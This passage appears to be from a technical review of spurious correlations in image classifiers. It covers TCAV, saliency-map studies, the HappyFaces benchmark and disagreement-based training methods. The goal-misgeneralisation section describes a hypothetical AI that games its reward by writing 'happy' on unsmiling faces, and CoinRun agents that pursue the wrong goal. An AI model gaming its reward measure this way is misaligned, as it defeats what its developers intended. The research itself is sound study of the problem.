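### Captions that are sometimes wrong

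In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wrote captions at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They replaced each correct caption with a random word with probability *p*, the noise level. At *p* = 0 every picture of a cab had the word "cab" on it, at *p* = 0.3 about three in ten had some other word, and at *p* = 1 the captions carried no useful information. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level.

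The researchers could not directly observe which cue each network used, so they tested all four on photographs without captions. They concluded that a network relied on the picture if its accuracy stayed high and on the caption if its accuracy fell.

The effect of the captions depended on the class. When tested without captions, accuracy on cabs stayed high at every noise level, even when the training captions had always been right. Accuracy on cucumbers was lower when the training captions had been reliable, and it rose as they became noisier. The same overlay in the same training set can therefore matter a great deal for one class and much less for another, and an average over classes would hide this. Kim and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps cabs are easier to recognise than cucumbers, which would make it easier for the network to learn from the image content.

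The purpose of the experiment was to check a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which looks for the cue inside the network. The user first collects examples of a concept, such as captions on a scrambled background. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the network's internal activity on these examples from its activity on random images, and the direction perpendicular to the boundary becomes the concept's vector *v*. If *a* is the activity that an image *x* produces in one layer, and *h*(*a*) is the resulting score for a class, the sensitivity of that score to the concept is

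*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

*S*(*x*) is positive if a small step towards the concept raises the network's score for the class. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which *S*(*x*) is positive. It agreed closely with the networks' accuracies on images without captions. For cabs, the picture mattered more than the caption in all four networks. For cucumbers, the picture's TCAV score rose as the captions became less reliable.

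### Whether people can see which cue a network used

A more common way to inspect a network is with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influence its output. Kim and colleagues asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to judge such maps. The maps came from the networks trained at 0% and 100% noise and were drawn using two methods.

Each person saw maps for only one of the networks and did six tasks, one for each combination of class and method. In each task they looked at four photographs with their maps. They then used ten-point scales to rate how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and a five-point scale to rate their own confidence.

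The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, people either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or rated the wrong one as more important. People were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one of the two methods conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

The study's way of deciding the right answer has a weakness, because a network that does well without captions may still follow the caption when there is one, as Palepu and Beam's network did with its watermarks. For cabs at 0% noise, people thought the caption mattered more, and the study counted this as a mistake. Testing the network on a cab captioned "cucumber" would have settled the question better. The network trained at 100% noise doesn't have this problem, because its captions were useless in training.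 Even for that network, people looking at the maps for cabs could not tell that the picture mattered more.

Ross and colleagues were more optimistic about these maps. In one of their Decoy MNIST examples, the network mistakes a 7 for a 3, and the map highlights the grey square in the corner. They concluded that users could detect the problem this way, but they based this on examples, not a trial with people. The highlight is also easier to notice in Decoy MNIST than in a photograph, because a bright spot stands out more in an empty corner than among letters and objects.

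### A few patched images among thousands

In the experiments so far, all of the training images had overlays. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, asked how few such images are enough for a network to learn the correlation. They mention an earlier face-recognition dataset that contained a picture of Tony Blair in front of a pink background. The classifier trained on it gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to anyone in front of pink.

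One study used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), which have 50,000 or 60,000 training images each. The researchers picked one class as the target, added a pattern to a handful of its images, and left the others unchanged. Some patterns were small patches in a corner, and others were random noise spread over the whole image.

To measure the effect, they compared the network's output on each test image with and without the pattern. Their "spurious score" is the share of test images for which the pattern raises the predicted probability of the target class by more than 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes. All three datasets have ten classes, so the threshold is ten percentage points.

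With the strongest noise pattern, the score was significantly higher with three patterned images than with none. This held for all three datasets and both reported target classes, with five networks trained for each setting. In some cases, one image out of 60,000 was enough for a clear increase. Noise spread over the image generally had more effect than a small patch. On CIFAR-10, the networks learned the pattern even though random shifts during training changed its position.

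The probability of a class can rise by ten points without changing the predicted label, so these scores show that a dependence exists, but not that it does much harm. Yang and colleagues measured the harm separately by adding the pattern to test images from all the other classes. Accuracy on these images was already somewhat lower for networks that had never seen the pattern in training, especially with strong noise. Those networks serve as a neutral-overlay control because they had not learned to associate the pattern with any class. Accuracy began to fall further once the training set contained around 10 to 100 patterned images, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the data.

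An ordinary test would not reveal this behavior. Every network's accuracy on unmodified MNIST images stayed between 97.6% and 98.3%, regardless of the pattern or how many training images had it. Nearly all of the training images had no pattern, so the networks still had to learn to recognize the digits. They learned an additional rule from the few images with the pattern, and it had no effect unless the pattern was present.

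The same can happen with natural backgrounds. Yang and colleagues took photographs labelled by object and by setting, such as grass or water, and removed all pictures with one setting from the training data. They then put back a few of those pictures, all showing the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, ten such pictures were enough to make the network mislabel significantly more of the other objects in that setting as that kind of object.

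### Reliability, visibility and exceptions

The table below compares the main results of the experiments with an overlay on every training image. The last column gives the score of a comparable network trained without the planted cue.

| Experiment | Cue matches label in training | Cue at test | Score | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | always | random | 55% | 96% |
| Digit and photograph | always | random | AUC about 0.5 | 95.4% accuracy |
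| Class numbers, CIFAR-10 | always | absent | below 40% | above 70% |
| Class numbers, ImageNet | always | absent | below 30% | above 50% |
| Coloured MNIST | 80% or 90% | matches in 10% | 17.1% | 73.0% |

Ranking the cues by these scores would be a mistake because the experiments use different tests, networks and numbers of classes. Coloured MNIST has the lowest accuracy, but its test reverses the cue, while the others randomise or remove it. Comparisons within a single experiment are safer.

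The caption experiment provides the best evidence of this kind about reliability. For cucumbers, less reliable captions went with better accuracy on bare photographs, as expected. The cab results hardly changed, however, and the networks that relied on a 95% cue when perfect ones were available show that making a cue less reliable doesn't always lead a network to use the image content instead.

How visible a pattern is to a person poorly predicts whether a network will learn it. A half-transparent number and 22 altered colour values each brought CIFAR-10 accuracy down to 40% or less. How strongly the pattern registers in the network probably matters more, as Yang and colleagues' comparison of patterns suggests. But they also found that weakening the pattern or changing the network's design did not reliably remove the dependence on it. Larger networks did not always learn the pattern more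 easily in their experiments, which conflicts with Sagawa and colleagues' finding on network size.

These experiments provide the least evidence about exceptions. None of them adds conflict images one at a time, which would test the linear model's prediction that a single one can be enough to undo a dependence. Coloured MNIST has thousands of exceptions, but the digit's shape predicts the label less well than its colour does. The caption experiment replaced class names with random words, and a cab with the word "rabbit" on it is not a conflict image, because "rabbit" isn't one of the three labels. The network can learn from such images that captions can be useless, but not that they can point to the wrong class. Yang and colleagues varied the number of images with the pattern, but all of those images had the target label. We therefore know that one to three images can be enough to create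 a dependence, but not how many conflict images it takes to undo one.

These results are also fairly old for the field. Shah and colleagues' four image networks and Evtimov and colleagues' ResNet-18 are all convolutional designs from 2018 or earlier, and the Decoy MNIST network was far smaller. Many classifiers now start from a model already trained on a very large collection of images, so they may easily extract both the words and the objects before anyone plants an overlay. Yang and colleagues' experiment with backgrounds did start from a network trained on ImageNet, and ten pictures were still enough in most of the trials. The section on training methods describes a 2026 experiment that plants watermarks in CelebA photographs.

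## HappyFaces: written words that contradict a facial expression

In the experiments above, researchers trained a network on images with two cues and then checked which one it relied on. In HappyFaces, which Aligned AI released in 2022, entrants instead have to build an algorithm that learns each cue separately, even though the two always match in the labelled images.

### The data and the task

Aligned AI divided its faces, each marked HAPPY or SAD, into three sets.

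| Set | Labels available for training | Combinations of face and word | Mix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | yes | smiling with HAPPY, not smiling with SAD | 0% |
| Unlabelled | no | all four | varies |
| Validation | no, used for scoring | all four, in equal parts | 50% |

Aligned AI also kept back a test set with a similar make-up to the validation set.

The algorithm must produce two classifiers, one separating HAPPY from SAD and the other separating smiling from non-smiling faces. It can train on the labelled and unlabelled images together, but it must not get any information, even indirectly, about which of the four combinations an unlabelled image belongs to.

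On some of the unlabelled faces, the word doesn't match the expression, so an algorithm can look for two classifiers that give the same answers on the labelled images but different ones on some of the unlabelled images. DivDis, a method from Lee et al.'s *Diversify and Disambiguate*, works this way. Aligned AI used it for comparison.

### Why either answer could be wrong

Suppose a classifier trained on the labelled set is shown an unsmiling face with HAPPY written on it. In *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, Aligned AI suggests that a typical network might answer "happy" because the text is more prominent than the expression. That answer is wrong only if the developers wanted the classifier to recognise emotions rather than extract text, and a classifier that answers "sad" is no better at identifying which task they intended.

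Aligned AI therefore wants the algorithm to produce both classifiers and then ask a person about an image on which they differ. The answer selects one of the classifiers, which settles how to label all the other conflict images. Some existing systems notice an unusual image and ask a person to label it, but the answer is mainly about that image.

One question is enough only if the classifiers are fairly accurate. Suppose each gets 85% of conflict images right and their errors are independent. They give different answers when both are right (72.25% of these images) or both are wrong (2.25%). If a person labels one image on which they differ, the label will point to the wrong classifier about 3% of the time (2.25/74.5). A few more labels would make choosing the wrong classifier very unlikely.

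Aligned AI places the task between a Bayesian approach and ordinary machine learning. A Bayesian would start with a list of possible tasks, including reading text and recognising emotions, before seeing any ambiguous image. Standard training produces one classifier and learns nothing from unlabelled images. In HappyFaces, the algorithm should form several hypotheses, but only once the unlabelled images make the difference between them matter.

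### Goal misgeneralisation and wireheading

Aligned AI offered the benchmark as a small model of goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system competently pursues a goal that fitted its training but was not the one its developers intended. One example is a system that prescribes medicine and encounters a baby after training only on adults. Ideally, such a system would recognise that its training may not determine what to do, reinterpret its goal as new data arrive, and ask a person if the possible goals conflict. HappyFaces simplifies this by using a classifier instead of an agent, and the algorithm retrains once on all the unlabelled images and needs to ask only once.

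Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, use a formal definition. Let *R* be the intended reward, *R*′ another reward and π the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. Write π^*R* for a policy that maximises *R*. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if

in training: π ≈ π^*R*′ ≈ π^*R*

in new environments: π ≈ π^*R*′, but π^*R*′ differs from π^*R*

For the faces, *R* would reward correct answers about the expression, and *R*′ would reward correct answers about the word. A classifier with an overlay-following rate near 100% fits the definition because it still reports the word competently. One that follows the word on only half of the conflict images may just be guessing.

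Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI gave a more dramatic version in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. He described the example as a toy model of wireheading, where a system raises the measure of its success without achieving what the measure stands for. In his version, an AI system gets its reward from images labelled "happy" or "sad". At first, it makes no difference whether the reward is for the words or the smiles. Once the system can change the text on the images it produces, it ends up producing non-smiling faces with "happy" written on them.

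HappyFaces covers only part of this story. The classifier never writes on an image or gains anything by doing so, and Aligned AI supplies the conflict images. A good score shows that an algorithm can find both interpretations when such images are available, but not that an agent would avoid exploiting the easier one. Armstrong said that they started with image classification to get practical experience that could inform the theory, not because it was especially relevant to the larger problem.

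Armstrong and his co-workers then tried the idea on agents playing CoinRun, a simple video game in which the only reward comes from collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going right were equivalent. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 new levels with the coin in random places.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
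|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the reward | 71.70% |

The standard agent did little better than one that only moved right, and it sometimes kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) is Aligned AI's method for finding several interpretations of the same training data. ACE used images from 50 new levels, without rewards, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for going right. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures.

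After that choice, the ACE agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins. The standard agent did not, so the chosen reward may not explain all of the improvement. But Armstrong and colleagues also found that the ACE agent went back for the coin in the situation where the standard agent stayed at the wall, as one would expect if its goal had changed.

### How the benchmark scores an algorithm

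Both HappyFaces scores depend on the mix rate of the unlabelled set. The task gets harder as the mix rate falls, because fewer images have a written word that contradicts the facial expression. Aligned AI ultimately aims to develop a method that needs only one such image.

The first score is the lowest mix rate at which performance passes 0.9. The second is the average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%. If *P*(*r*) is the performance after training with mix rate *r*, this average is

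*A* = (1/0.3) ∫ *P*(*r*) d*r*, with *r* running from 0 to 0.3

Aligned AI calls this score a normalised area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots performance against mix rate, so the score is not comparable with the AUCs in the X-ray and digit experiments. Only the training data change with the mix rate, and the validation set always has equal numbers of the four combinations.

A performance of 0.75 sounds respectable but is easy to reach. Suppose both classifiers read the word perfectly and neither looks at the face.

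| Validation image | Word classifier | Expression classifier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, HAPPY | right | right | 100% |
| Not smiling, SAD | right | right | 100% |
| Smiling, SAD | right | wrong | 50% |
| Not smiling, HAPPY | right | wrong | 50% |

The average over the four equal groups is 75%, and it would be the same if both classifiers used only the expression. Any two classifiers will average 75% if they get the agreeing images right and always match each other on conflict images, because their shared answer is right for one task and wrong for the other. This is true even if a coin toss decides that answer. This fits Aligned AI's remark that an algorithm can be right 75% of the time by mostly random behaviour, and that only performance above this level matters.

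For the first score, Aligned AI also requires both classifiers to get more than 90% of the images right. This is stricter than requiring an average above 90%. An algorithm with 99% accuracy on the words and 86% on the expressions would average 92.5% but still fail because of the expressions, which are probably harder to learn.

### The published results

Aligned AI reported a performance of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and a normalised area of 0.903. If the classifiers got all the agreeing images right, 0.925 means they averaged 85% on the conflict images. On a scale where 0.75 is 0% and perfect performance is 100%, the two results are 70% and about 61%.

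The figures are also reasonably consistent with each other. At a mix rate of 0%, the unlabelled set has no conflict images, so nothing in the data shows that the cues can disagree, and performance should be about 0.75. If performance rose in a straight line from there to 0.925 at 10% and then stayed level, the area would be 0.896, slightly below the reported area.

The benchmark's own makers produced the results, using a method called "extrapolate" and a variant tuned for low mix rates, neither of which had been published. The comparison with DivDis also favoured the new method, because DivDis works best at a mix rate of around 50% and the second score covers only 0% to 30%. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* reports that methods like DivDis are highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled data.

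In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) tested a version of ACE on six other datasets, so their results don't confirm the HappyFaces figures. The results do suggest that tuning for low mix rates has a drawback. The version of ACE that assumed a mix rate of at least 10% beat the other methods at 10%, but it performed worse as the mix rate rose.

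### Is it just clustering?

In a comment on the post, one reader argued that the task looked more like clustering (sorting unlabelled data into groups) than like coping with unfamiliar data. The reader proposed sorting the unlabelled images into four clusters. Two of them, A and B, would match the labelled "happy" and "sad" images, and the other two, C and D, would be new. One classifier would then call A and C happy, and the other would call A and D happy. If C contained the smiling faces with SAD written on them, the first classifier would go by expression and the second by word.

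The reader did not expect this procedure to win, because the clustering step ignores the labels. They suggested semi-supervised clustering, which uses labelled examples to help find the groups. That seems to be the right description of the task, because two perfect classifiers sort the images into the four groups, and the four groups are enough to construct the classifiers.

This clustering is still difficult because photographs of faces also differ in hair, pose and lighting, and an algorithm set to find four clusters might separate the images by any of these. At a mix rate of 10%, with the two kinds of conflict image equally common, each makes up 5% of the unlabelled set. An ordinary clustering algorithm could easily fail to separate them and split the two large groups instead.

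### Cropping the image

Another reader, who wanted to organise a hackathon, asked how to stop participants from training one classifier on the text in the lower part of the image and another on the face in the upper part. The reply was to ask participants not to cheat, since cropping the images would use their own knowledge of what the features are.

Cropping would probably solve HappyFaces. Because it needs no conflict images, it should work just as well at a mix rate of 0%, where an algorithm without outside knowledge can't tell whether to classify by the words or the expression. Performance far above 0.75 at that mix rate would therefore be a reason to check how the entrant obtained it.

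A commenter also questioned whether using outside knowledge should count as cheating, since a customer who buys a safety system from a startup would want it to contain plenty of knowledge about the problem. Aligned AI agreed that companies should employ engineers with this knowledge. It said it intended the benchmark as a toy model of a tool to use on top of their work, which would monitor a deployed model and help when features that used to occur together no longer do. The commenter accepted this. The ban on cropping makes sense for that purpose, because engineers can only crop out a cue they already suspect.

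### Why two features?

HappyFaces requires exactly two classifiers, and Armstrong acknowledged in the AXRP interview that this number reflects a human judgement about which features matter. His example was double MNIST, where each image has one handwritten digit above another. Two 0s are labelled "zero", and two 1s are labelled "one".

People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left or upper right curve of a 0 would also be enough to classify the images. Armstrong counts hundreds of such features. The unlabelled data determine which of them are worth distinguishing. The two whole digits are the useful features if the data contain many images with a 0 above a 1 or a 1 above a 0, but other features are useful if the data contain digits whose left and right halves don't match.

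A word classifier could tell HAPPY from SAD by the word's length or just its first letter. These cues always occur together in HappyFaces, so we can't tell from the score which one the classifier uses. It might fail on the word GLAD, and testing it on HappyFaces wouldn't reveal this.

Armstrong's answer works if the unlabelled data separate the features people care about and no others. Real photographs may separate other features too. Daniels and colleagues list this as a limit of ACE, whose classifiers can learn to disagree because of unrelated features while still doing well on the labelled data.

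### The human_age challenge

In January 2023, EffiSciences opened a competition in France with a very similar dataset called human_age. EffiSciences named the HappyFaces post as the inspiration in its announcement. The images are 218 by 178 pixel celebrity photographs from CelebA with "old" or "young" written on them, and the task is to classify the person's age.

EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023) explains that the word matches the face in all 20,000 labelled images. The roughly 70,000 unlabelled images are split equally among the four combinations of word and expression, with about 17,500 images each, so the mix rate is 50%. A suggestion under the HappyFaces post was to run two challenges, at mix rates of 50% and 10%. EffiSciences used only 50%, which suits DivDis but doesn't test whether an algorithm can manage with few conflict images.

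The scoring is simpler than in HappyFaces. The score is the accuracy of a single set of answers about age, so an algorithm that reads only the word gets 50%, not 75%. Entrants could submit answers repeatedly, so someone with two classifiers could submit answers from both and keep the one with the higher score. This replaced the question that Aligned AI put to a person. Repeated scoring could also reveal more than that question did, because entrants could keep adjusting an algorithm to improve its score on the same images. These were the unlabelled images they had trained on, whereas HappyFaces has separate images for scoring.

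EffiSciences gave DivDis as a baseline. After training on a subset of human_age, it reached 64% accuracy. It may have classified every image correctly when the words matched the person's age but only 28% when they conflicted, or it may have ignored the words and judged age badly.

DivDis reached 97% on human_hair, a practice dataset where the label was hair colour. EffiSciences describes hair colour as much simpler to classify than age. The difference between the two scores suggests that, even at a favourable mix rate, a method may struggle to find the intended cue if that cue is hard to learn. EffiSciences later listed four winners of the challenge without their scores, so the DivDis baseline is the only published result on its page.

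The rules banned hand-labelling, other datasets, and pretrained models except those trained on ImageNet. One commenter asked whether an entrant could take an ImageNet model, select the activations that seemed relevant to faces but not to text, and train a classifier on those. This would require no hand-labelling, but like cropping, it would rely on a person who already knew which cue to ignore.

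## Training methods meant to recover the intended cue

When the overlay matches the label on every labelled image, a method needs information from another source to do better than standard training. The table groups the methods in this section by the information they need. An overlay label records which overlay an image has (for example, HAPPY or SAD), separately from the image's ordinary label.

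| Method | Labelled conflict images | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis, D-BAT, ACE | none | unlabelled images, some of them conflict images, and later a few labels |
| Group DRO | some of every kind | overlay labels for all training images |
| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | some of every kind | overlay labels for a small balanced set |
| RR-ClArC | at least one class with both overlays | overlay labels for a sample of images |
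| Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) | none | a person who judges altered images |

### Two classifiers that have to disagree

DivDis, Aligned AI's ACE and a third method, D-BAT (diversity-by-disagreement training), all train a pair of classifiers with the help of unlabelled images such as those in HappyFaces. They do this by adding a term to the loss that favours different answers on these images:

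loss = error of both classifiers on labelled images + α × disagreement term on unlabelled images

The number α sets how much the second term counts.

The methods differ mainly in the disagreement term. For an unlabelled image, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities of "smiling" that the first and second classifier give. D-BAT averages the following quantity over the unlabelled images, as *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* sets out:

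−ln[*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂]

The square bracket contains the probability that the two classifiers give different answers. If one is 99% sure of "smiling" and the other is 99% sure of the opposite, the term is 0.02. If both are 99% sure of "smiling", it is 3.92. D-BAT therefore favours disagreement on every unlabelled image, even when the face and the word indicate the same label and two good classifiers should agree. It trains the first classifier by standard training, then trains the second to disagree with the first.

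Lee et al., who developed DivDis, had an objection to maximal disagreement. A classifier that always gives the opposite answer to another one disagrees with it completely, yet uses exactly the same cue. DivDis instead makes the two sets of answers statistically independent, so that knowing one classifier's answer is no help in guessing the other's. Let *P*(*a*, *b*) be the share of unlabelled images for which the first classifier answers *a* and the second *b*, and let *P*₁(*a*) and *P*₂(*b*) be the shares for each classifier on its own. DivDis minimises their mutual information:

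Σ *P*(*a*, *b*) ln[*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*₁(*a*)*P*₂(*b*))], summed over the four pairs of answers

This is zero when the answers are independent, and positive otherwise. A classifier could also reach zero by calling every unlabelled face "smiling", so DivDis can add a term that keeps each classifier's share of "smiling" answers close to an expected value, such as the share in the labelled data. The two classifiers are separate final layers, or "heads", on one shared network, and they train at the same time. A training step takes roughly twice as much computation as a standard one.

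ACE asks for disagreement on only some of the unlabelled images. The user states a minimum mix rate, and Daniels and colleagues apply the disagreement term only to that share of the images, choosing those on which the classifiers already disagree most. With *k* images of each kind, the term is

(1/*k*) Σ [−ln *p*₁ − ln(1 − *p*₂)] + (1/*k*) Σ [−ln(1 − *p*₁) − ln *p*₂]

The first sum covers the *k* images most likely to get "smiling" from the first classifier and "not smiling" from the second. The second sum covers the *k* images most likely to get the opposite labels.

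### One step of ACE

With 1,000 unlabelled faces and an assumed mix rate of at least 0.1, split evenly between the two kinds of conflict image, ACE trains on 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 images of each kind.

Suppose that for one face the first classifier gives "smiling" a probability of 0.7 and the second gives it 0.4. The probability that the first answers "smiling" and the second "not smiling" is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the probability of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. ACE computes both probabilities for all 1,000 faces and makes two lists, one of the 50 faces with the highest values for the first kind of disagreement and one of the 50 with the highest values for the reverse. If this face is on the first list, it adds −ln 0.7 − ln 0.6 ≈ 0.87 to the sum for that list, and the training step pushes 0.7 towards 1 and 0.4 towards 0. The faces on neither list, about 900 of them, have no effect on the disagreement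 term. ACE makes new lists for the next step.

The two classifiers initially differ only in their random starting parameters, so the first lists are little better than guesses. The procedure magnifies these small differences, and it works if the largest ones relate to the face and the word. Daniels and colleagues reduced the effect of early mistakes by raising the assumed mix rate gradually from zero during training. They also made the lists from small batches. With 64 unlabelled images in a batch, an even split gives only three of each kind at the full rate of 0.1.

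An even split can be badly wrong. In their version of CelebA, where the label is hair colour and the competing cue is gender, one kind of conflict image is 49 times as common as the other. For such data, they merged the two lists and took the highest values overall.

### How the true mix rate affects each method

A sensible disagreement term should be as low as possible when one classifier always classifies the face correctly and the other always classifies the word correctly. Whether it is depends on the unlabelled data.

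With equally common classes and a mix rate of 50%, the perfect pair's answers are independent, and the DivDis term is zero. At a mix rate of 10%, the pair gives the same answer on 90% of the images and the term is 0.37, so DivDis can lower its loss by making one classifier worse. The perfect pair minimizes D-BAT's term only at a mix rate of 100%, where every unlabelled image is a conflict image. It minimizes ACE's term at any mix rate at or above the assumed one, if there are enough conflict images of each kind. If the user assumes 50% and the truth is 10%, each list has 250 places for about 50 real conflict images, and training pushes the classifiers to disagree on about 400 faces where they should agree.

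Daniels and colleagues prove these conditions for two classifiers. A method that meets its condition can still fail, because a wrong pair of classifiers may have an equally low loss. For example, standard training meets the condition, but two copies of a classifier that reads the word fit the labelled images perfectly.

They tested the predictions on six datasets in which the two cues were completely correlated in the labelled data, including the cars and trucks with digits above them, and varied the mix rate of the unlabelled data from 10% to 100%. DivDis did best at 50% and got worse on either side, while D-BAT did best at 100% and got worse below that. ACE with an assumed minimum mix rate of 50% beat the other methods whenever the true rate was 50% or more, even D-BAT at 100%, but did poorly at lower rates. These comparisons average the accuracy on both cues over all six datasets, so they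 don't show how well each method found the intended cue.

D-BAT also had a low median score at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues think this comes from the datasets in which neither cue is much simpler than the other. D-BAT relies on its first classifier to learn only one cue. If standard training makes that classifier use a mixture of face and word, the second classifier learns to disagree with the mixture.

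*Unraveling the key components* reached similar conclusions about DivDis and D-BAT in separate experiments. It used the images that join digits to cars and trucks, and varied the mix rate, which is the share of unlabelled images where the digit conflicts with the vehicle. Moving away from a method's best mix rate lowered its accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Both methods fell to chance as the mix rate approached zero, and no disagreement term could prevent this.

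The same paper gives a simple example of how DivDis can fail to find the intended rule. The points lie in a square, the intended rule separates left from right, and the first classifier has learned to separate top from bottom. If all the unlabelled points are conflict points, independence requires the second classifier to disagree with the first on exactly half of them. The second classifier therefore learns a diagonal boundary that uses both cues, whereas D-BAT recovers the intended rule.

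The choice of network mattered nearly as much as the mix rate. On Waterbirds and another photograph dataset, switching from the best combination of architecture and pretraining to the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. By changing the unlabelled data, the researchers could make a simple network succeed and ResNet-18 score at chance, or the reverse. Many pairs of classifiers fit the labels and disagree in the required way, and the network's design affects which pair training finds. Training more than two classifiers did not help meaningfully.

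In practice the developer doesn't know the true mix rate. Daniels and colleagues propose running ACE with a range of assumed rates and measuring its loss on held-out images. The loss should stay about the same until the assumed rate exceeds the true one, then rise. This signal was very strong on artificial datasets and moderate on realistic ones. They admit that their rule for interpreting it is ad hoc, because they already knew the true mix rate and the test results when they set its threshold.

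### A few labels choose the classifier

None of this identifies which classifier uses the intended cue, so Lee et al. ask a person to label a few of the unlabelled images. They rank the images by how far apart the classifiers' outputs are (|*p*₁ − *p*₂| for two classifiers), have the top *m* labelled, and keep the classifier that gets the most right. They used 16 labels by default, and in some experiments one was enough. In tasks with complete correlation, DivDis with 4 labels beat two methods that used 128 labels to retrain a network.

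The ranking saves a lot of labelling when conflict images are rare. At a mix rate of 10%, a random sample of 16 images contains 1.6 conflict images on average. About 19% of such samples contain none and are almost useless for choosing.

Lee et al. also suggest that a person could choose between the classifiers by looking at heatmaps of the labelled images, which would need no new labels. But people read such maps badly in Kim and colleagues' experiment with captions, so choosing with new labels seems safer. Neither approach works if neither classifier in the pair learned the face.

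### Results on Waterbirds

The ACE paper reports exact figures, each with its spread, for the original Waterbirds dataset. In this dataset, 5% of the labelled pictures are conflict images, so the correlation is incomplete, which is not the problem the three methods were designed for.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7% ± 2.9 | 51.1% ± 10.2 |
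| DivDis | 91.0% ± 3.2 | 67.7% ± 8.1 |
| ACE, assumed mix rate 0.5 | 92.8% ± 0.4 | 70.9% ± 2.3 |
| ACE, assumed mix rate 0.1 | 88.9% ± 1.3 | 53.9% ± 12.8 |
| D-BAT | 60.2% ± 19.4 | 33.1% ± 23.4 |

ACE's 3.2-point lead over DivDis in the worst group is smaller than the spread of the DivDis result, so it is weak evidence that ACE is better at finding the bird. ACE was clearly better at finding the background, with 90.7% accuracy against 72.9% for DivDis. Both advantages depend on the assumed mix rate. A cautious user who assumed a rate of 0.1 would have gained very little over standard training in the worst group.

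D-BAT's poor score is consistent with the explanation about mixtures. When Daniels and colleagues supplied background labels for the training pictures, so that one classifier could learn the background directly, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy rose from 33.1% to 50.3% and its average accuracy from 60.2% to 89.6%.

The researchers used the true labels of the test data to decide which classifier to score on birds and which on backgrounds. Such labels are called oracle data because a real user would not have them. Their use probably matters less than the spread, since a few labelled conflict images would usually lead to the same choice. Aligned AI's involvement is another reason for caution. The company employs two of the six authors, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, and paid for part of the research, and the paper describes ACE as "patent pending". ACE's developers produced these figures themselves,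 as they did the HappyFaces results.

### Using labelled conflict images

When the overlay and the label are not perfectly correlated, the labelled data already contain some conflict images, but a large network can memorise them. Four methods are meant to make better use of these images or to create new ones.

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) changes what training minimises. Sagawa and colleagues introduced it in the same paper as Waterbirds. Using the same groups as worst-group accuracy, it looks for the parameters that make the loss of the worst group as small as possible:

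θ̂ = argmin over θ of max over groups *g* of (average loss in *g*)

In practice, Group DRO trains on all the groups at every step and gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. If a network memorises the conflict images, its loss is low in every group and further training changes it little, so Group DRO needs strong weight decay and early stopping. It can also add *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* images, where the user chooses *C*. The addition for a group of 8 images is then seven times that for a group of 392.

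Deep feature reweighting (DFR) starts with a network trained in the standard way. It assumes that the network has learned to detect both the face and the word, and that only the last layer gives too much weight to the word. The developer makes a small set with the same number of images from each group and retrains only the last layer on it. In the linear model with *B* = 3, this would mean keeping the two inputs and replacing the weights (0.1, 0.3) with (1, 0). If gradient starvation has kept the network from learning anything about the face, the last layer has no face features to use.

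RR-ClArC (right-reason class artifact compensation) penalises sensitivity to the overlay inside the network. It uses a concept vector *v*, as TCAV does. One way to compute it is to take images of a single class, average the network's internal activity for those with the overlay and for those without, and subtract. Keeping to one class stops the vector from picking up the smile as well. If *a* is the activity in the chosen layer and *h*(*a*) the resulting output, the training loss becomes

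standard loss + λ(∇*h*(*a*) · *v*)²

The quantity in brackets is TCAV's sensitivity score, so training makes the output respond less to a small step in the direction of the overlay. P-ClArC, an older, related method, instead adds a fixed operation to the network that removes the component along *v* from every image's activations. Both methods depend on an accurate *v*. If *v* partly overlaps with the direction for a smile, the correction also damages the network's smile detection.

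Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates new conflict images. Suppose the network classifies a serious face overlaid with the word SAD as "not smiling". A generative model searches for a small, realistic change that switches the network's output to "smiling". It might turn up the corners of the mouth or change the word. A teacher, normally a person, then checks the altered picture. If the face is now smiling, CFKD discards the picture. If only the word has changed, the network relied on the word, so CFKD adds the picture to the training data with its original label, "not smiling". The developer then retrains the network on the enlarged dataset. This can work even when the original data contain no conflict images, whereas Group DRO and DFR need examples from every group and RR-ClArC needs both overlays in at least one class.

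### A watermark that tracks the smile

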